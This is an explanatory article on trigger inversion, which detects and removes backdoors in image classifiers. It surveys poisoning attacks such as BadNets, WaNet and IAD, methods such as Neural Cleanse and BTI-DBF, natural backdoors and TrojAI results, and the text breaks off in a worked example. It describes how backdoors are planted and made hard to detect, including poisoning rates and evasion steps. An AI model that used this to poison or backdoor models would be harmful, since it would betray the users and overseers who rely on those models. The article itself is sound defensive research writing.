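# Separating benign features from backdoor features in trigger inversion

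## What is trigger inversion and what should it recover?

Trigger inversion is a way to inspect an image classifier that may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. A backdoored model classifies ordinary images correctly, but when an image carries a certain pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Trigger inversion uses the trained model's weights and a few clean images to search for an input change that activates the backdoor. A defender can use the result to decide whether to trust the model, or to try to repair it.

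Trigger inversion matters because many organisations run models they did not train. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors in AI models. They note that users of third-party and open-source models often have little or no view of the training data, so they may have only the finished model to inspect. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, though it needs a lot of computation.

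### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can poison CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, by stamping a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of some randomly chosen images and changing their labels to "bird". The victim then trains on the whole set. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reran this standard attack and found that about 75 altered images were enough for it to work, a poisoning rate (the share of training images the attacker altered) of 0.15%.

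The attack works because the corner pattern is the one thing the altered images have in common. A truck labelled "bird" looks nothing like a bird, so the easiest way for the model to fit the label is to associate the pattern with "bird", and that association then works on almost any picture. Turner and colleagues also tried stamping the pattern only on correctly labelled images of the target class. The attack mostly failed, even with a quarter of the class stamped, because the model could already recognise those images from their content and learning the pattern did little to help it fit the labels.

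The planted trigger is the pattern or transformation that the attacker used in training, which in the example is the corner pattern. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images, here "bird".

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the early demonstration of a backdoor attack that later work builds on. Their street-sign classifier read a real stop sign near their office as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence, after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would not have noticed the attack.

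### Six attacks and two scores

Tests of inversion methods often use the same six attacks, which differ mainly in what the planted trigger looks like. BadNets overwrites a small fixed patch of pixels. Blended, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), faintly mixes a second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the whole image. Blending a pattern k into an image x at ratio α gives αk + (1 − α)x.

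*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends every image slightly with one fixed, smooth warping field instead of pasting in a pattern. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colour levels in the image and disguises the loss with dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), or IAD, trains a generator network to draw a different trigger for each image, and trains the classifier to ignore a trigger drawn for another image. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues uses no false labels. It alters only images from the target class, and distorts them before adding the trigger so that their content is hard to recognise and the model relies on the trigger instead.

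The attacks also differ in how much the attacker controls. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker can only add images to the training set, without seeing the model or the rest of the data. In a face dataset of about 600,000 images, 115 blended images could be enough for a success rate above 80%. In WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, the attacker runs the training and can therefore add steps that make the backdoor harder to find. For instance, WaNet's "noise mode" also trains the model on randomly disturbed warps with correct labels, so that the model responds only to the planted warp.

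In an all-to-one attack, the model assigns every triggered image to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, it assigns each triggered image to the class after its true one, so it classifies a triggered 3 as a 4, and the last class wraps around to the first.

Benign accuracy (BA) and attack success rate (ASR) describe the outcome. BA is the share of clean test images that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. For ASR, Turner and colleagues count only images that do not already belong to the target class. Otherwise, with ten equally large classes, a flawless clean model would have an ASR of 10% because it classifies the target-class images correctly.

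An attacker wants a high BA and a high ASR, while a defender wants to push the ASR towards zero without losing much BA. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a clean model had a BA of 94.88%. A WaNet model had a BA of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%, and a BppAttack model had a BA of 94.54% and an ASR of 99.91%. An all-to-all attack succeeds when the model outputs the shifted label. The model has to recognise the true class before it can shift it, so the ASR tends to stay below the BA. On a dataset of faces, WaNet's ASR was 99.33% in the all-to-one version but 78.58% in the all-to-all version, just under the model's BA of 78.73%.

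### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the complete model, and so can read every weight, run any image through it and compute gradients. The defender also has a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave each defence they tested 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender has no triggered images and does not know the target class, the form of the trigger, or whether the model has a backdoor.

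Open weights do allow a look inside. The method of Xu and colleagues, BTI-DBF for short, treats the classifier f as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor g, made up of the convolutional layers, turns an image into a set of internal activations, or features. A classification head h, the fully connected layers at the end, turns those features into a class:

f(x) = h(g(x))

The activations between a model's input and output are a natural place to look for a backdoor. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, while the trigger left the other neurons unaffected. Backdoor features are the activations through which the trigger produces the target class, and benign features are those the model uses to classify clean images correctly. Not every attack separates the two this cleanly, but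 the distinction lets later methods search for the backdoor in the activations instead of the pixels.

### Neural Cleanse, the starting point

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced trigger inversion in 2019 in *Neural Cleanse*, which searches for the smallest change that pushes every image into a chosen class. In a clean model this change is large, but in a backdoored model the planted trigger does the same with a small change, because an attacker who wants to avoid notice keeps the trigger small. So for the target class, the smallest change that works cannot be larger than the planted trigger.

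The search describes a candidate trigger with two objects. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the original colour alone and 1 replaces it completely. The stamped image is

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a candidate class t, the method then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

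Σ ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

with the sum running over the clean images x. The first term is the classification loss ℓ, which is low when the stamped images land in class t. The second is a penalty on the size of the mask, |m|, the sum of its values, which for a solid patch is simply the number of pixels it covers. The weight λ sets how heavily size counts, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the stamped images still reach class t. A single mask and a single pattern have to work for all the images at once.

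Since the defender does not know the target class, the search must run once for every class. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, each class took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole loop took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. A faster version, which stopped the searches early and finished them only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of others, took 1.3 hours.

The loop produces one candidate trigger per class, and the last step checks whether any of them is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse measures how far each class's mask size is from the median mask size, then divides that distance by the median of all such distances to get an anomaly index. The median distance is first multiplied by 1.4826 so that it approximates the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Neural Cleanse treats a class as a target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller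 than the median.

Suppose a ten-class model yields masks of 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 pixels. The median is 80 and the median distance from it is 10, or 14.8 after scaling. The class with the 12-pixel mask is an outlier, with an index of 4.6, but the class with the 60-pixel mask is not, because its index is only 1.3.

This worked well in the original tests, where all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. But the attacks in those tests suited the method, and its assumptions are easy to break. On a traffic-sign model with 32 × 32 images, Wang and colleagues found that the target class's mask stopped standing out once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels. When more than 8 of the model's 43 classes had separate backdoors, there were too many small masks for any to look unusual. An all-to-all attack is doubly hard for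 the method because every class is a target and no single trigger is meant to send all images to the same class.

The stamping formula is an assumption too. It fits a BadNets patch exactly. It can also express a blended picture as a faint mask over the whole image, but that mask is much larger. A mask of 0.2 on all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image has a size of 205, compared with 9 for a three-by-three patch. A warp moves colours that are already in the image, so no fixed pattern reproduces it. Nguyen and Tran say Neural Cleanse fails on IAD because no single small pattern activates the backdoor on all inputs. Even a small pattern that works on every image may not be the planted trigger.

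Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *BAN* that most earlier inversion methods still followed this design, including its search over every possible target class. BTI-DBF is one of the exceptions.

### Detecting, naming and repairing

Few uses of trigger inversion require recovering the planted trigger pixel for pixel. The accuracy a defender needs depends on how they will use the recovered trigger.

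Detecting a backdoor only requires showing that some class is suspiciously easy to reach, which a distorted or incomplete trigger can do. Accurate triggers also do not guarantee detection. In the traffic-sign model with many infected classes, Neural Cleanse recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, but the outlier test still failed.

Identifying the target class is harder than detecting that a model has a backdoor. On the face-recognition model with 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse correctly flagged the model as backdoored, but it marked 24 classes as targets when only one was. For BTI-DBF, Xu and colleagues measure target identification separately. They run the recovered triggered images through the model, guess that the most frequently predicted class is the target, and count how often they are right over 50 trials. They call the result the detection success rate, which is slightly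 misleading because every model in the test has a backdoor and the score depends on finding the target.

Repairing a model by removing its backdoor is the most demanding use of trigger inversion. The defender needs triggered images that affect the model's internals much as the attacker's images do, though they need not look the same. A backdoor usually responds to a range of patterns around the planted one, so Xu and colleagues compare recovered and real triggered images by their features at the extractor's output instead of by their pixels.

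A recovered trigger can differ greatly from the attacker's and still help detect and remove a backdoor, as one model tested by Wang and colleagues shows. The attacker had built a square trigger, with a mask size of 3,481, to excite particular neurons in a face-recognition network. Neural Cleanse flagged the model and identified the right target class, along with one wrong one. It recovered a different pattern that activates the same backdoor, with a mask size of 311 and in another part of the image. Wang and colleagues used this alternative trigger to choose which neurons to switch off. After they switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's square still worked on 87.3%. Unlearning, which fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels, reduced the square's success rate to 3.7%.

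## Why does inversion find something other than the planted trigger?

The alternative trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered from the face-recognition model looked nothing like the attacker's square, but it activated the attacker's backdoor. Inversion can also return a pattern unrelated to any backdoor, because it searches for a small change that moves images into class t, and a planted trigger is only one such change.

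### What the loss measures

The Neural Cleanse loss does not depend on why the model responds to a pattern. Many later methods describe the trigger more flexibly, but they still try to maximise the average probability of class t over clean images from other classes, as Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*.

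Yang and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to show where this goes wrong. Each class k has a weight vector w_k, and an input y gets the score w_k · y for that class. For every class, a detector finds the highest score that any input of length 1 can reach:

l_k = max w_k · y, subject to ‖y‖ = 1

The best input points in the same direction as w_k, so l_k is the length of w_k. For an ordinary class, w_k is a weighted sum of the class's clean training images. For the target class, the triggered images add another term to this sum. The detector's score is the length of the whole vector, regardless of how much of it comes from clean or triggered images.

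Suppose the target class's vector is the sum of a part of length 3 from clean images and a perpendicular part of length 2 from the trigger. Its total length is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Another class with very distinctive images could have a vector of length 4 without any trigger, and the detector would rank that class above the real target.

This leads to two kinds of error. In a clean model, a class with strong features of its own can look like an outlier and cause a false alarm. In a backdoored model, such a class can stand out as much as the target class, so the defender misses the backdoor or names the wrong target. Yang and colleagues add that the second error is also likely when the poisoning rate is very low, because the trigger then has a weaker effect on the model.

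### Three things that can pass for a trigger

Intrinsic class features are the benign features that distinguish one class from the others. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) give the wings of an aeroplane as an example. If a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a search for the smallest change that makes it predict "aeroplane" may find something like a wing.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A 25 × 25 pixel patch in the top-left corner made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch visibly contains a junco's eye and beak. The two birds look alike, so a few details are enough to change the classification.

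The misleading features can also come from the image's original class. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), some newer attacks hide the trigger among those features, and imprecise inversion then tends to recover those features instead of the trigger. Similarly, in language models, words typical of a class can look like trigger words (*CSO-LLM*, 2026).

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small change that makes a model misclassify most images, whether or not anyone poisoned the model. The standard form has no target class and need not resemble anything, and a limit on the change to each pixel keeps it hard to see. Xu and colleagues build a version with a target class, t. They go through a small set of clean images, and whenever the model does not yet classify a perturbed image as t, they find the smallest extra change that makes it do so and add this to the perturbation. They stop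 when the perturbation reaches a set error rate, 60% in their tests.

A natural backdoor is a trigger-like pattern that works on a model nobody poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a fixed transformation that changes the model's answer while a person would still see the original class. The transformation can be clearly visible, such as a patch or a colour filter, so the term covers more than universal perturbations. Some natural backdoors consist of class features. One is the junco patch, which makes the model classify hummingbirds as juncos.

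Some papers use the term differently. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses it for everyday objects that already appear in public photographs. An attacker can turn these objects into triggers by relabelling the images, so these backdoors do come from poisoning.

### How far size separates a planted trigger from the rest

For every class of every model, some pattern makes the model predict that class. In Xu and colleagues' tests on 50 clean CIFAR-10 models, the recovered patterns had an average size of 51.59 with Neural Cleanse and 48.99 with their own method. In one model with a BadNets backdoor, the optimised universal perturbation had a size of 4.49 for the target class and an average of 53.76 for the other classes. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that training on the trigger gives the model a shortcut from every class to the target, and a universal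 perturbation tends to follow it.

A universal perturbation can therefore help a defender find the target class if the planted trigger is small. The triggers in these CIFAR-10 tests measured two by two or three by three pixels, and none of the methods wrongly flagged any of the 50 clean models. The difference in size between the planted trigger and natural patterns will narrow as the trigger grows or the patterns shrink.

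A natural pattern can be smaller than a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues searched an ImageNet classifier from PyTorch's official website for a patch that would make it assign every image to one class. The patch they found covers 0.9% of the image, about 22 × 22 pixels, and works on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted patch they compare it with, from a poisoned ImageNet model, covers 4.6%.

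This comparison is weak evidence about planted triggers in general, because the attacker chose the size of the planted patch and had no need to minimise it, while the search for the natural patch penalised size. But it does show that a patch can't be attributed to an attacker just because it is smaller than some fixed size.

To measure how common such patterns are, Tao and colleagues collected 56 normally trained models, of which 40 classify images and most of the rest classify text. They searched for natural versions of the triggers used in 20 published attacks, and counted a pattern only if it was no larger than the attacker's version. They found at least one natural backdoor in every model, and 315 in total. The best of three existing scanners found 65 on the same models, all of them patches.

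The total depends on what counts as a backdoor. One of the attacks pastes half of an image from another class over the picture. Its natural version succeeded 99.95% of the time on average across 20 CIFAR-10 models, which Tao and colleagues call unsurprising. A person might also hesitate over the right label for such a picture. Ordinary patches are a fairer test, and their success rate averaged 88.31% and exceeded 75% on every model.

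Warps behaved differently, with the natural version of WaNet's trigger averaging only 31.50%. Tao and colleagues conclude that ordinary models have no natural backdoors of this type, because such distortions do not occur in real photographs. A warp that reliably changes the prediction is therefore better evidence of tampering than a patch that does the same. An inversion method that can express many kinds of trigger will detect more attacks, but there are also more natural patterns it could find.

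Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built four of them on three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked on more than 70% of images, though one type dropped to about half on some models. The models share little except their training set, so they probably learned the same superficial regularities from it.

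Patches this effective can exist in every ordinary CIFAR-10 model without causing false alarms. Neural Cleanse raised none on Xu and colleagues' 50 clean models because its outlier test compares the classes with one another, and natural patches of similar size in all ten classes don't stand out. They become a problem when one class is far easier to reach than the rest.

### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

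TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, gave its competitors large sets of clean and backdoored models to tell apart. In its second round, the models classified synthetic traffic signs set against street photographs, with 5 to 25 classes per model. Half of the models had a backdoor triggered by a coloured polygon on the sign or by an Instagram filter.

Liu and colleagues report natural backdoors that are hard to distinguish from planted ones in up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models. In one clean model, two classes are blue octagons that differ only in a small central symbol. The scanner ABS, which uses the behaviour of internal neurons to decide which classes to search, looked for a patch that would make the model classify one sign as the other. The patch it found resembles the second sign's symbol and is about as small as a planted trigger. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported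 a backdoor.

The planted polygons in this round covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A tighter size limit reduces the false alarms but prevents ABS from finding the larger triggers.

In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues give a far lower figure for the same round. They took each team's best entry and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. They found 2 among the 72 clean models in the round 2 test set. In most other rounds up to round 12, the share was between 4% and 14%.

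The 40% is how often a clean model contains a pattern that could pass for a planted trigger, while the 2 in 72 is how often most of the best entries misclassified a clean model, with or without such a pattern. Those entries could include corrections for natural triggers. For instance, Liu and colleagues competed with ABS combined with EX-RAY, which discards a trigger if its features largely match those that already separate the two classes.

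Reese and colleagues also found that the misjudged clean models often had more adversarial training, though not in every round. In adversarial training, a model learns from deliberately perturbed, correctly labeled images so that small changes affect it less. The finding is puzzling because the report elsewhere describes natural triggers as prevalent in models without such training. One possible explanation is that many of the misjudged models have no natural backdoor and confused the detectors for other reasons. Reese and colleagues leave open whether these models have any real natural vulnerability.

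They tested for natural vulnerabilities directly in round 11, again on traffic signs. For both clean and poisoned models, they optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, and repeated each attack five times from different random starts. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of its area and matched the form of the planted polygons.

Some of these small patches had very high success rates, but only on poisoned models, and in many of those cases inversion had found the planted backdoor. Among patches with a success rate above 80% whose starting class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the attacker's chosen label. Once Reese and colleagues removed the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models looked similar. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, which worked almost every time,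 and that these vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

That conclusion is hard to extend to other rounds. Only one of Round 11's 108 clean models was commonly misjudged, so there were almost no false alarms to explain. The round's models had also received adversarial training of varying strength. The ImageNet patch that worked on 93.82% of images shows that a clean model can be much more vulnerable than Round 11's were.

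Reese and colleagues report that inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the competition's rounds, despite natural patterns. They score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In round 2, three teams using inversion scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.71, with the highest score going to the Purdue University team that had developed EX-RAY. The spread suggests that performance depends a good deal on how a method handles the search and the patterns it returns. The remaining weaknesses that Reese and colleagues list include large or inconsistent triggers, several triggers for one target class, and triggers designed to look like benign patterns in the data.

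### Missed backdoors and wrong target classes

Class features can also hide a real backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran three methods on 100 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, half with a two-by-two trigger and half with a three-by-three trigger. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in 7 models, and TABOR, a later method of the same type, missed it in 8. Universal Soldier, which starts its search from a universal perturbation instead of a random point, missed it in 2.

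Xu and colleagues believe that the two older methods missed these models because they captured a feature of the class instead of the trigger. They support this with pictures of recovered patterns, but no test that isolates the cause. In the same study, Neural Cleanse and TABOR also missed all 15 models with an IAD backdoor, which Xu and colleagues attribute instead to the difficulty of reaching such a complex trigger from a random starting point.

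Models that connect images with text allow a more controlled test. CLIP, the best known of these, places images and captions in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest description. Any phrase can serve as a class, so a defender cannot search for a trigger for every class in turn.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, therefore identify the target first and invert the trigger afterwards. They apply a universal adversarial perturbation to clean images and compare the model's predictions before and after. Their guess for the target is the class whose share of the predictions rises most:

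target = argmax over y of (P_adv(y) − P_clean(y))

This relies on the same shortcut Xu and colleagues describe. But Sun and colleagues also found that adversarial images and triggered images stay far apart in the model's feature space, even when both move towards the target class's description. A perturbation can therefore lead to the target class without reproducing the trigger's effect inside the model.

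Inversion can also identify the wrong target class. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces one such failure of InverTune to the adversarial patch it uses to find the target. The researchers first tested a CLIP model with a backdoor that made it classify images as "banana" when the trigger, a small optimised patch, was present. When they added InverTune's adversarial patch instead, the model classified 76.34% of images as "banana". They then built a second backdoor with the same target, but used a faint pattern spread over the whole image as the trigger. This time, the adversarial patch made the model classify 72.95% of images as "screen" and almost none as "banana".

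The mistake made the repair largely ineffective. The new trigger worked on 93.77% of images before the defence, and still worked on 72.62% after InverTune treated "screen" as the target. When Wang and colleagues reran the procedure with "banana" as the target, the success rate fell to 3.45%, and accuracy on clean images was identical. They were testing a rival to their own defence, but only the target label changed between the two runs, so the wrong label must account for the difference.

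A second attack with a spread-out trigger gave a similar result. The real target was "mushroom", but InverTune misidentified it as "maraca", whose share of the predictions rose from 0.126% to 8.680%. The share for "mushroom" reached only 1.012%, and the trigger still worked on 55.70% of images after the repair.

Wang and colleagues also show that the form of the perturbation matters. On the "mushroom" model, they ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how much each gained in probability under different perturbations. "Mushroom" ranked first under a faint change to the whole image but 218th under a local patch. For a model whose planted trigger was a patch, the target class ranked first under a local patch and 147th under a global change. A search restricted to the wrong kind of change can miss the backdoor and find an unrelated weakness instead, as it did with "screen".

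### Does a natural backdoor count as a false alarm?

Tao and colleagues argue that a natural backdoor is as dangerous as a planted one, because an attacker can exploit both in the same way. They compare it to a software flaw, which needs fixing whether a programmer introduced it by accident or on purpose. An attacker can download a clean model and search it for a natural trigger without poisoning anything. On this view, flagging such a model is correct.

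Reese and colleagues describe how someone might exploit a natural weakness. A model that sorts aerial photographs may learn to associate football pitches with schools, since schools often have them and military bases rarely do. An adversary who knew this could make the model classify a base as a school by building a pitch there.

Liu and colleagues take the opposite view, although several of the same researchers worked on both papers. They regard natural backdoors between similar classes as inevitable and say that neither the model nor its maker is to blame for them. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which are of little use if they raise too many false warnings. A model with a planted backdoor is malicious and people should not use it as it stands, but they can use a model with a natural backdoor if they take care.

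Like Liu and colleagues, Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" when they analyse clean models, because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. But they warn that natural vulnerabilities can reach worrying success rates and may matter wherever even a modest loss of reliability is a problem.

Some natural backdoors are easier to remove than others. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on natural patch triggers, and the success rate of such patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. Triggers made from half of another image still worked every time. Some natural backdoors therefore come from a model's reliance on superficial features, which retraining can reduce, and others come from real overlap between classes.

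Whether a natural backdoor counts as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. It is a false alarm for someone checking whether a supplier tampered with the model, because it isn't evidence of tampering, but not for someone deciding whether the model is safe to deploy. When trigger inversion is a step towards repairing the model, a natural pattern is the wrong result in either case, because training the model to ignore it may leave the planted trigger working. BTI-DBF is designed to avoid this by identifying the benign features before searching for a trigger.

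## How can benign features be separated first and the trigger inverted afterwards?

Xu and colleagues, who developed BTI-DBF, argue that earlier inversion methods model the backdoor features first, even though the defender knows least about them. The defender has no triggered images and doesn't know the target class, but does have clean, correctly labelled images, which show which features the model uses to classify clean inputs. BTI-DBF finds those benign features first, then looks for a trigger that acts through the others.

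Two earlier methods also search among internal features, but work the other way round. One is FeatureRE, introduced in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022). It assumes that triggered images all have nearly the same values on a small group of activations, whatever else the images show. For each pair of source and target classes, it trains a network that alters images and a mask that selects this group, until those activations are enough to make the model predict the target class.

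*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) also learns a transformation of the image, so that a warp or a colour filter can become a simple pattern in the transformed version. It repeats its search for every class, and requires the activations that the trigger affects to determine the prediction regardless of the other activations.

FeatureRE and Unicorn both have to search for a trigger that makes the model predict a chosen class, and strong features of that class can produce the same prediction. Both methods also limit in advance how many activations the backdoor can occupy, by default to 5% of the feature space in FeatureRE and 10% in Unicorn.

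A reviewer of the BTI-DBF paper objected that the ABS scanner had already separated backdoor features from benign ones before inverting a trigger. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues agree that the separation is not new but claim that the order is. ABS and the other methods fit the backdoor features first, which requires some assumption about how the attacker makes triggered images, while BTI-DBF fits the benign features first.

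### Finding the benign features

BTI-DBF splits the classifier into a feature extractor g and a classification head h, then searches for a feature mask m. This mask holds one weight between 0 and 1 for each activation that g produces, whereas the mask m in Neural Cleanse applied to pixels. A weight near 1 marks an activation as benign.

In the CIFAR-10 models that Xu, Liu and colleagues examined in *BAN*, the extractor produces 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, so the mask has 8,192 weights. Each channel has a separate weight at each grid position, so it can count as benign in the middle of the image but not in the corner where a patch might sit.

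The search leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts only the mask, to minimise

Σ [ ℓ(y, h(g(x) ⊙ m)) − ℓ(y, h(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m))) ]

where the sum runs over the clean images x with their correct labels y.

The first loss measures the head's error when it classifies an image from the features that the mask keeps, so it is low when those features are enough for the correct answer. The second loss measures the same error for the features that the mask leaves out. Because of the minus sign, the search favors masks that make this second loss high, so that the left-out features lead to wrong answers.

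The first loss alone would do little to make the search leave anything out, since a mask of all ones gives the head everything it normally uses. The second loss can favour leaving a feature out because Xu and colleagues use cross-entropy, the standard classifier loss. Cross-entropy is moderate when the head has no information and gives every class equal probability, but much higher when the head confidently predicts a wrong class. If a feature pushes every image towards one of ten equally common classes, that class is wrong for nine images in ten, so leaving out only that feature can score better than leaving out nothing.

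A backdoor feature has this property if it is slightly active on clean images, because even weak activity counts towards the target class. But if the mask leaves out useful features, the kept features classify the images less well and the left-out features classify them better, so both losses get worse.

The search determines how many features are benign, so the defender does not have to. However, Xu, Liu and colleagues point out that the objective does not limit the size of the mask, and the search can drift towards keeping every feature.

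The weights can also take values between 0 and 1, so an activation can count as partly benign. In their reply to the reviewers, Xu and colleagues say that this lets the method separate features even when the same neurons contribute to both benign and backdoor behaviour. In their view, ABS assumes that each neuron contributes to only one of the two.

### Building a trigger from the remaining features

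With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains a generator G, a network that takes a clean image and returns an altered version of it. The generator's objective is to minimise

Σ ( ‖(g(x) − g(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(g(x) − g(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖ )

subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

where ‖·‖ is a distance, by default the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences.

The generator learns to keep the first distance small, which is how far the alteration moves the benign features, and to make the second large, which is how far it moves all the other features. The limit τ keeps the altered image close to the original. The recovered trigger for that image is the altered image minus the original, G(x) − x.

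Neural Cleanse represents the trigger with one pattern and one pixel mask for all images. BTI-DBF's generator can change each image differently, so it can imitate a warp or IAD's image-specific triggers. But BTI-DBF uses a single feature mask for all images, so the different triggers have to act through roughly the same features.

Neither objective contains a target class, so BTI-DBF needs only one run per model. The mask search uses only the true labels of the clean images, and the generator training uses no labels. Neural Cleanse needs one search per class, and FeatureRE needs one per ordered pair of classes, or 90 for a ten-class model. BTI-DBF took about a minute on CIFAR-10.

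The defender can identify the target class only after running the altered images through the model and counting the predictions. If the generator has activated an all-to-one backdoor, the model should assign images from every class to the same class, so the most frequent prediction is the best guess for the target. An all-to-all attack has no single target, but the altered images can still be useful for repair because unlearning pairs them with their true labels.

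This method finds the target indirectly. The generator's objective rewards movement in the features outside the mask, not a changed prediction, and the prediction changes only if those features have enough influence on the head. When Xu and colleagues removed the mask and let the generator move all features, the most frequent prediction was the wrong class in more than half of the trials for most attacks.

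The procedure returns a generator even when the model is clean, because it can always train one to move the features the mask leaves out. To find out whether the model has a backdoor, a defender has to check how strongly the predictions concentrate on one class.

### The algorithm and its settings

In the original CIFAR-10 tests, the full procedure ran as follows:

1. Set every weight in the feature mask to 0, so that no feature counts as benign at the start.
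2. For 20 iterations, compute the mask objective on the clean images and adjust the weights with a step size of 0.01.
3. Fix the mask and train the generator for 30 iterations, also with a step size of 0.01. If an altered image is within τ of the original, use the feature objective. If it is further away, ignore the features and only reduce the distance.
4. Run the altered images through the model and take the most frequent prediction as the target class.

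In the third step, the limit τ determines what the generator is trained to do. An untrained generator produces images that look nothing like the originals, so it first has to learn to copy its input. It starts to move features only once the copies are within the limit. If this takes an image past the limit, the next update pulls it back, so some altered images may end up slightly beyond it. The code published by Xu and colleagues also has a separate pretraining script, which the user runs before the inversion.

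BTI-DBF's generator is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then expands it to its original size, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the first stage to the second. FeatureRE and Unicorn also use U-Nets, so they can express complicated triggers too. BTI-DBF differs from them mainly in what its generator has to achieve.

Xu and colleagues set the limit τ to 0.3. In their tests, the method identified the target class most reliably when τ was between 0.2 and 0.3. A very small limit may not leave room for the trigger, while a large one allows many changes unrelated to it. They advise defenders to choose τ based on their needs or their knowledge of likely attacks, so the method still relies on some assumptions about the trigger.

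The value 0.3 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the scale of the distance. The planted BadNets trigger in these tests was a 2 × 2 square. Changing a patch of that size from black to white gives a plain ℓ2 distance of √12, or about 3.5, on pixel values between 0 and 1, so the limit presumably applies to some scaled or averaged distance.

The split between g and h comes after the last convolutional layer. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting ResNet-18, the network in their main tests, at earlier layers. This made little difference for BadNets, where the method found the target class in 94% of trials even at the 11th layer. For IAD, it found the target in 16% of trials at the 15th layer, compared with 100% at the 17th and last. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network needs more layers to memorise a complicated trigger.

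FeatureRE shows a similar pattern. Its average detection accuracy over four attacks rose from 86.5% when the network was split at the 9th layer to 94.75% when it was split at the last layer. Wang, Mei and colleagues attribute this to deeper layers keeping different image features further apart. The two explanations are compatible, and both suggest that the quality of the separation depends on which layer the defender uses.

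Xu and colleagues report that using more clean images than their usual 5% of the training set gives better results, but that the method still works reasonably well with 1%. It can't run without clean images because both objectives depend on them. It also needs access to the model's internal activations and gradients, so it doesn't work on models that a defender can only query.

### A worked example

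The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers, and the model is small enough to check by hand. Its feature extractor produces three activations, a1, a2 and a3. The head turns them into two scores, called logits, and the class with the higher logit wins:

class 1: 2·a1

class 2: 2·a2 + 3·a3

The activations a1 and a2 are benign features of classes 1 and 2. The activation a3 is the backdoor unit, and class 2 is the target class. The defender has two clean images:

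- image A, from class 1, with features (2, 0, 0.2)
- image B, from class 2, with features (0, 2, 0.2)

The model classifies both correctly. The backdoor unit is active on each, but too weakly to change the prediction. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss of an image is ln(1 + e^d), where d is the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right one.

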